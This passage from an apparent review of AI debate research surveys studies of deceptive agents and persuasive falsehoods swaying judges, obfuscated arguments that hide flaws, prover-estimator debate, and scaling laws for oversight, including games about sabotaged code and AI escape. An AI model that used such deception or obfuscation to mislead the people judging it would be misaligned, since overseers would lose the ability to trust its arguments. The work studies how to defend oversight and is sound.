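Warnings have a mixed record against deliberate deception. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026) paired a GPT-4o mini agent with an adviser that always defended a wrong answer. The agent accepted the wrong answer every time without a warning, but rejected it in 47 per cent of trials with one. Rejection rose as high as 87 per cent when the agent no longer had to be concise, perhaps because it worked out its own solution first. An agent that rejected all advice would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't show whether the warning would also make an agent reject correct advice. *When collaboration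 fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) found that simple defensive prompts did not reliably stop a persuasive adversary, and neither did adding agents or rounds.

Removing the deceptive agent is not enough either. In the object-tracking experiment, honest agents kept spreading the false testimony after Yan and colleagues removed the agent that gave it. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made false majorities rarer but did not help the groups find the right answer. A system that discovers a deceptive agent therefore also has to trace and recheck every later message that relied on that agent's testimony, which requires a record of where each statement came from.

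## Does the more persuasive side win when it is wrong?

Judged debate is meant to defeat a deceptive agent because lies are harder to defend than to refute. This works only if an honest opponent can find the flaw in a false argument and the judge recognises the flaw once the opponent points it out. Evidence against the idea would include a false argument whose flaw no capable opponent could find, verdicts that change with an argument's style while the evidence stays the same, or judges who choose the true side no more often after a debate than before it.

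Arguing for the true answer seems to make an adviser little more persuasive when no opponent argues back. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the true answer helped advisers only when people were already very confident in their own answers. When people got no feedback, a model with a record of always being wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and one with a perfect record 38 per cent. If the true side has an advantage in debate, most of it must therefore come from having an opponent who argues back.

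### Do model judges fall for a forceful falsehood?

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model calmly explained the correct answer. Another defended a false answer as forcefully and emotionally as it could, without expressing doubt. A third copy read both arguments in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

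Even the smaller models wrote false arguments that persuaded the judge, and the judge was often highly confident in its wrong verdicts. Agarwal and Khanna therefore weight each verdict by a confidence score *c*, which is the judge's own confidence rating divided by 5, times the probability the judge assigned to the answer it chose. The *confidence-weighted persuasion override rate* is the sum of *c* over the wrong verdicts divided by the sum of *c* over all verdicts. The first row below uses the paper's example, and the other three are invented.

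| Verdict | Own rating | Probability of chosen answer | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4/5 | 0.92 | 0.736 |
| Right | 3/5 | 0.80 | 0.480 |
| Right | 4/5 | 0.75 | 0.600 |
| Right | 2/5 | 0.60 | 0.240 |

The judge is wrong on one question in four, but its weighted error rate is 0.736/2.056, or 36 per cent, because it was most confident when it was wrong. A judge that was equally confident on every question and wrong on 36 per cent of them would have the same weighted rate, so the weighted rate should be reported alongside the plain error rate.

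For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers leave out details the judge needs, and that emotional language has more effect in longer ones.

The experiment doesn't show how many errors persuasion caused. The forceful argument was always for the false answer, and the judges never answered without reading the arguments, so some may have already believed the misconception. Each side also spoke only once, so the honest agent had no chance to refute the other side's argument.

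*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. All 14 of its model judges tended to score incorrect mathematics solutions higher when the solutions contained persuasive language. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that stronger models' verdicts on hard legal questions were also unstable under irrelevant changes to the order of the parties or arguments.

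In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested newer judges in full debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose the statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterwards. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9. The fall could be due to chance. The rise is barely statistically significant, and more than 40 experiments on model judges would produce a few such results by chance.

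Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges deliberate. When the judges on a panel were alike, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even though the correct minority had been more confident. When the judges were varied, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

### Can style sway human judges?

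*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories whose solutions were known. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. Each side described the case, then argued, then gave a rebuttal. The judges had not read the story, so they had to rely on the debate.

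The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- **Anchoring**: the debater keeps returning to a fact from its opening and measures everything else against it.
- **Verbosity**: the debater speaks at greater length and adds a second reason with its own supporting facts.
- **Jargon**: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or technical terms.
- **Fallacies**: the debater reasons badly, for example by generalising from one incident or pretending that only two explanations exist.

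The researchers applied each style to the right side and to the wrong side, in two versions each. Adding one plain debate per story brought the total to 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit.

On average, the styles shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the study found no evidence that the styles differed in effect.

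| Style | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The styles seem to have helped only second speakers, although just 72 people judged the plain debates. In those debates, people sided with the first speaker 70.8 per cent of the time. They did so 49.7 per cent of the time when the second speaker used one of the styles, and 66.9 per cent when the first speaker did. The average of 8.6 points is half the gap between those last two figures.

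Those 72 people identified the culprit only about 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. This arguably counts against debate more than the effect of style does, because the true answer had no visible advantage even when neither side used a trick. However, mystery writers try to mislead their readers, and the researchers had deliberately picked an innocent suspect who looked guilty.

Accuracy in the manipulated debates was about the same, at 52 per cent, because the styles helped the right side as often as the wrong one. Based on the estimate, accuracy would probably have fallen by about nine points if only the wrong side had used them. The study didn't test debates in which both sides used them.

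### What does the 8.6-point shift measure?

Liu and colleagues selected their manipulative arguments for persuasiveness. Six language models first judged every debate, and the researchers kept a manipulated version only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points come from these selected arguments, and an average attempt at jargon or padding would probably sway people less. However, a debater determined to win could also try out drafts on other models and keep the ones that worked.

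The researchers also rewrote only one side and left the opponent's turns as they were, so nobody pointed out a false dilemma or translated the jargon. The experiment shows that style can sway judges when the opponent doesn't respond to it, but not what would happen if the opponent exposed it. The verbose style also adds a reason and supporting facts, so some judges may have responded to the extra evidence.

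Judges seldom spotted the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 30 per cent of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly said which side was biased. These judges had chosen the biased side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the rest. Spotting the bias may not have protected them, since people may be readier to call a side biased after rejecting it. They were no more accurate than the others, because the manipulated side was right about half the time.

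Attention to physical evidence helped judges in one story, "The Diamond Necklace". The culprit's heels had left marks in a carpet, while the innocent suspect had large pockets in which he could have hidden the necklace. Of the judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict, 29 out of 34 were right, compared with 4 out of 16 of the others. In another story, the judges who cited physical evidence did worse, with 12 out of 19 right compared with 31 out of 41 of the others. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help only when that evidence settles the case.

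People can still learn from a debate when they start with a mistaken belief. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, but they still chose the false statement more than 40 per cent of the time.

### Does the order of speaking matter?

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The researchers see this as an advantage for the first speaker. But that side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could exist just because the stories where it spoke first were easier.

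*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect with a model judge. Four models debated 145 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word.

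Researchers can reduce the effect of speaking order by having both sides write each round without seeing the other's new argument. The judge then reads the debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers average the two verdicts. This doesn't work when the sides take turns, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

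The 2025 study mainly tested whether it is harder for models to defend a position they don't hold. Carro and colleagues counted an answer as a model's belief if it was the model's most common answer over five attempts and stayed the same when they reworded the question. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. The researchers say this supports the idea that lying convincingly is hard.

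The judge's opinions may explain much of the result. On each question, it chose the same position about 85 per cent of the time, whichever debater argued for it. If the debaters and the judge tend to share opinions, a model that argues for its own belief is usually also arguing for the position the judge already favours. A different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

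An agent can also sincerely believe something false. An agent that trusted the press release in the burglary example would sincerely argue that the claim was *supported*, so any advantage of sincerity would help the wrong side. Models also don't reliably argue for what they believe. When Carro and colleagues described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead of its own.

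A debater can mislead even when it wins honestly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them when the verdict is correct. In the burglary example, an agent could win by arguing for *conflicting evidence* while choosing facts that made the police look dishonest.

### What if nobody can find the flaw?

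The prime-number debate in the first section works because Bob can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people and finds that a dishonest debater can often keep the opponent from locating the error. The debater splits a false case into many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both sides know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaw is. The paper calls this an *obfuscated argument*.

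Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick mathematical test proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far too hard. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below a certain size and none above it. At least one of those statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors.

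The honest debater can only reply that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct proof, so the judge sees much the same dispute in both cases. Checking a few steps doesn't help much, because if one step in a thousand is wrong, checking one step at random misses it 99.9 per cent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain why factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about their physics debates, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they had studied. The debater keeps adding plausible sub-claims that are probably true if its answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if that answer is wrong. It doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

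### How does prover-estimator debate respond?

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent, Bob, a different task. He only has to judge how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the *prover*, says whether the original claim is true, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that it is.
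2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims that together settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They split that sub-claim in the same way and continue until a person can judge what remains.

Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more points if the error is larger. Suppose she splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob can reject the original claim because one sub-claim must be false, and still give each sub-claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. If she splits that sub-claim the same way in the next round, his error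 will typically be about a hundredth of a percentage point.

If Alice is honest and Bob wrongly doubts her, she can trace his error through successive rounds. Eventually, his probabilities must contradict either each other or the person's final judgment. Each round is worth more points than the last, so exposing the contradiction late makes up for any points she lost earlier.

This works only if Alice's argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. Formally, if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most *ρε*, so a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

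Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. It would take flaws in a quarter of the supportive studies, or a sixth of all the studies, to overturn that majority. If those flaws are randomly distributed among the supportive studies, each one has a one-in-four chance of being wrong when the conclusion is wrong, so *ρ* is 4.

| Argument | *ρ* |
|---|---|
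| Two-thirds of studies support a claim that needs a majority | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support it | 50 |
| A proof of 100 steps, all of them necessary | 100 |

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is about 64 debates for the first argument and 125,000 for the second. Short chains of reasoning are less of a problem. In the burglary example, an argument with three necessary steps would have a *ρ* of 3. The steps are that the 30 per cent figure comes from the police table, that the table counts only burglaries, and that burglary does not represent all crime.

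Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they would rather reject both. The method therefore avoids rewarding obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting some honest ones.

The method also requires that Alice can answer all her sub-claims correctly when she is honest. Bob needs comparable ability and more computation than Alice. The upper bound on his extra work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round, and this factor exceeds a billion with ten sub-claims. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy another way. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. In July 2026 the researchers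 published a corrected version of the main theorem, which had originally used a faulty definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. In this version, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too unstable. Otherwise he picks one of her sub-claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supportive must not support it, so a random pick catches her at least one time in four. The guarantee covers each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better on the same kind of problem if it only asks people for their judgments and uses no knowledge of how they reach them.

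Both theories assume that the person answers the final small question correctly. That may be reasonable when the question is whether a note under a table mentions only burglaries. But if people consistently misjudge certain kinds of question, a dishonest Alice can steer the debate towards a question of that kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

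## When does a debate help a weaker judge find the truth?

Experimenters have tested whether judges who read a whole debate choose the right answer more often than judges who hear one adviser or nobody. This is a simpler question than those the prover-estimator theories address.

The early results depended on whether the judge could see the evidence. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, found no gain from short debates about a text, and a two-turn follow-up found none either. Debate then beat consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. Elasky and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks when the judge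 can also read the text, so part of it came from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, got mixed results without a hidden text. Debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was far weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

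In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims that people already have opinions about. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

The judges were 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. For each claim, a judge answered true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o and answered again. Judges could question the models between rounds. The models could cite web pages from a prepared collection, which included misinformation supporting the false side. In consultancy, the adviser argued for the right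 answer about half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the gap for sceptical judges was not statistically significant.

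Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges made a harmful change in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions. The difference was largest among judges with low confidence, who abandoned a right initial answer 11.8 per cent of the time after debate and 40.7 per cent after consultancy. Judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it about equally often under both procedures.

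According to the paper's figures, judges advised by a single consultant were right 84 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it argued for the falsehood. Whether a consultant helps judges more than a debate does therefore depends on how often the consultant is right. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that argued for its own answer, consultancy would do better than debate once that answer was right more than about 70 per cent of the time.

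Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always stated 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

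The way the researchers chose judges may have favoured debate. All 68 people took part in consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their accuracy before the sessions was only slightly higher, but careful readers may learn more from an argument.

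Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time after a debate, about as often as people were. When the prompt gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human participants, it was right 77.3 per cent of the time, or 78.5 per cent if the debaters knew these details too. The debaters also ran on GPT-4o, so this does not test a weaker judge. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was right 70.7 per cent of the time after debate, 19 percentage points more than after consultancy.

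A replication on climate claims used only GPT-4o and Qwen as judges. A truthful consultant raised their accuracy and an untruthful one lowered it sharply, while their accuracy after debate was steadier. GPT-4o's accuracy after debate still depended on whether the truthful side spoke first. Qwen was less sensitive to the order and was sometimes more accurate than it had been without help. These results support the idea that debate limits the harm an untruthful consultant can do, but they are weaker evidence that debate makes a judge more accurate than it would be alone.

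### Can a debate correct a false belief?

In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people are less likely to have firm opinions. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each of ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion.

People first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government funded research into them and concluded they were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist is more likely to choose the false statement.

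The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Accuracy in the main debate group therefore started at 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its rise to 57.6 per cent was statistically significant. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

These two results are hard to compare because the groups started 10 points apart. A group that starts below chance may improve just by answering again, and the study had no group that answered twice without reading anything. The difference between the two final scores is also small enough to be random variation.

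Two other groups provide extra evidence, because they read debates in the same format and answered again before a discussion. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of people.

| Group | People | Correct before (per cent) | Correct after (per cent) | Beneficial changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 21 | 7 |
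| Debate, then discussion with models | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 | 18 | 14 |
| All debate readers | 324 | 48.5 | 58.6 | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 16 | 18 |

The gains in the second and third groups are not significant on their own. Across all three groups, though, 58 people corrected their answer and 25 abandoned a correct one, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Overall, accuracy started close to guessing and rose by about 10 points, so the 16-point gain in the first group probably overstates the effect.

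People with a false general belief improved more than the others. In the debate-only group, their accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, compared with 61.7 to 70.2 per cent for people with a true belief. Neither rise is significant by itself, and people with a false belief still did worse than guessing.

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. It raised average confidence from 57 to 73, while debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68. After a debate, people who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone in that analysis.

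Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. After the debate, 89 people judged a different pair of statements on the same subject and were right 58.4 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 67 per cent). The interval includes 50 per cent, so these people may have done no better than guessing, although the researchers conclude that the benefit carries over.

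### Do model judges gain as much?

The same debates gave most model judges little or no help. The table shows the percentage of statements each model judged correctly when the researchers had not told it what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
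| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, which left little room for a debate to improve their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell under consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent, and its final scores under the two procedures did not differ significantly.

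The smallest models would make poor supervisors however good the arguments were, because their verdicts depended heavily on which argument came first. The researchers showed them every debate in both orders. Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 42.4 per cent when it came second. Gemma was right 67.7 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

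Carro and colleagues also used prompts that told the models which general belief to hold, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. Debate tended to push GPT-5.2 further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 86.4 to 99.5 per cent with a true belief and fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief, by contrast, rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

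Consultancy affected Claude Sonnet 4 differently. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent when it held a true belief and rose from 11 to 21 per cent when it held a false one. One would expect this from a judge that often follows its adviser when the adviser is right half the time.

Planted beliefs are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The prompt instructed judges to answer from the assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction, even if it could recognise the better argument.

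### Is a panel better than a single judge?

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of the debate readers into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but had not discussed it together. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both gains are significant, but after the debate the two methods differed by only two groups out of 72.

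The gain looks larger for the majority vote than for individual judges partly because voting magnifies changes in individual accuracy. If three independent judges each improve from 46 to 59 per cent accuracy, their majority vote improves from 44 to 63 per cent.

Discussion after the debate did not help people further. In groups of two to four, accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two models, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could be chance.

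To test model judges, the researchers built panels in which judges given true beliefs outnumbered those given false beliefs by one, or the reverse, so accuracy started near 50 per cent. The table shows the final results for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

| How the panel decided | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3 |
| Majority vote | 53.8 |
| Discussion, then individual verdicts | 50.0 |
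| Discussion with forced consensus | 44.0 |

Forced consensus did significantly worse than the other three methods. Just before the discussion, the majority in those panels was right 49.0 per cent of the time. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 per cent of the time when they were free to disagree and 53.8 per cent of the time when they had to agree.

The scoring may make forced consensus look more misleading than it was. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened with about 16 of the 386 panels. The net loss from discussion was only 19 panels, so some of it, perhaps most, came from panels that reached no answer. A fact-checking system could send those cases to a person.

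Discussion made varied panels more accurate. The researchers drew seven judges from five models and gave them different invented backgrounds. Their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent during the discussion, a statistically significant change. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which was not significant. It isn't clear whether the different models or backgrounds helped, and the study did not test voting with varied panels. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference.

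### When is a critic worth hearing?

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict when debate will help. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model acted as critic and chose whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal. They compared this setup with open consultancy, where the proposer has no critic.

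Each judge's score is its *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for each class. An F1 score combines precision (the share of solutions the judge puts in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of solutions in that class that the judge finds). Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them. It is right 70 per cent of the time, but its F1 score is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

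The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1, and how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of only summarising what the participants wrote. Another model reviewed the transcripts to measure the latter.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy (per cent) | Judge checked, debate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
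| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. In these three pairs, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same.

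According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at recognising correct solutions than a judge who sees the solution without any arguments, and the judge must check what the critic writes. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. The critics were no better than the judges, and the judges checked less once they had read a critic's arguments.

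A debater that is better at checking solutions than at solving problems does not always help the judge much. The debaters in all five pairs solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems but correctly assessed 76 to 91 per cent of proposed solutions. In the last two pairs, however, the judge was about as good as the critic at assessing solutions, so the critic could add little.

Where debate helped, the judges' scores ended within 3 points of the critics', so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The judge's checking would matter more if the critic might be dishonest, but critics in this experiment were free to say what they thought.

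The benefit came from one independent criticism, and later speeches added nothing measurable. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. More computation alone does not explain the gain, at least on the programming problems, where adding a second independent consultant did not match debate.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions held or failed together in every pair, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and general ability may explain some of the difference. Elasky and colleagues add that their test does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides, where an opponent has to object whether or not it finds a fault.

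In the burglary example, a critic would have an advantage over the judge only if it had read the police table. Carro and colleagues similarly explain their own results by suggesting that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

### Would cooperation help weak judges more?

If a judge is too weak to check the arguments, the debaters might do better to settle the dispute themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this with expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one of them was right:

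1. Each model gives its answer and its reasons.
2. Each reads the other's message and identifies the *crux*, the specific point on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each reconsiders its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

In the debate condition, neither model could change sides. In another comparison, the judge read arguments that the two models had written without seeing each other's messages. The table shows the average accuracy of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, across three sets of questions.

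| What the judge read | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Cooperative discussion | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |

Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 points on average. Tossing a coin between the two models' answers would have scored 50 per cent, so these judges gained nothing from debate except a shorter list of answers. Independent advice beat debate with both pairs of models, and beat cooperation with the first pair. Always following the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent, more than any of the procedures, but a user would need to know which model was stronger.

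When the advisers cooperate, the judge has almost no role. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96 per cent of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the judge was wrong on about 40 per cent of the questions, nearly always because both advisers had settled on the wrong answer, as in the premature consensus described in earlier sections.

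Cooperation also lost its advantage over debate when the judges were better. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude as advisers to three judges, ranked by how well each answered each set of questions alone. Cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. A judge that can follow an argument seems to benefit from seeing both sides defended to the end.

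The researchers assume that the advisers are honest, and say that both debate and cooperation are vulnerable to dishonest ones. Cooperation may be especially easy to exploit, because a deceptive adviser only has to hold its position until the honest one gives way, which the honest adviser can't do in a debate.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how far a judge can fall behind the debaters before oversight fails. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the judge's rating is *G* and the debaters' is *H*, the judge's expected chance of success is

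1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The chance is 50 per cent at equal ratings and 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, if the judge is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating for general ability, based on a public website where people compare models' replies, and separate ratings for judging and debating. A gap of 400 points in general ability may therefore not mean the same gap in debate.

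On TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions from the previous section, models with more general ability were better judges, but the debaters' ratings stayed flat. A stronger model argues better for the truth as well as for falsehoods, so the two improvements can cancel out. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, the judges' and debaters' ratings were both mostly flat.

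The researchers then calculated how well supervision would work in a chain, where a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on up to the target. Every link must succeed, so three links that each succeed 80 per cent of the time succeed together only 51 per cent of the time. With the best number of links and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for three other oversight games, which involved finding a hidden enemy, spotting sabotaged code and stopping a simulated AI from escaping.

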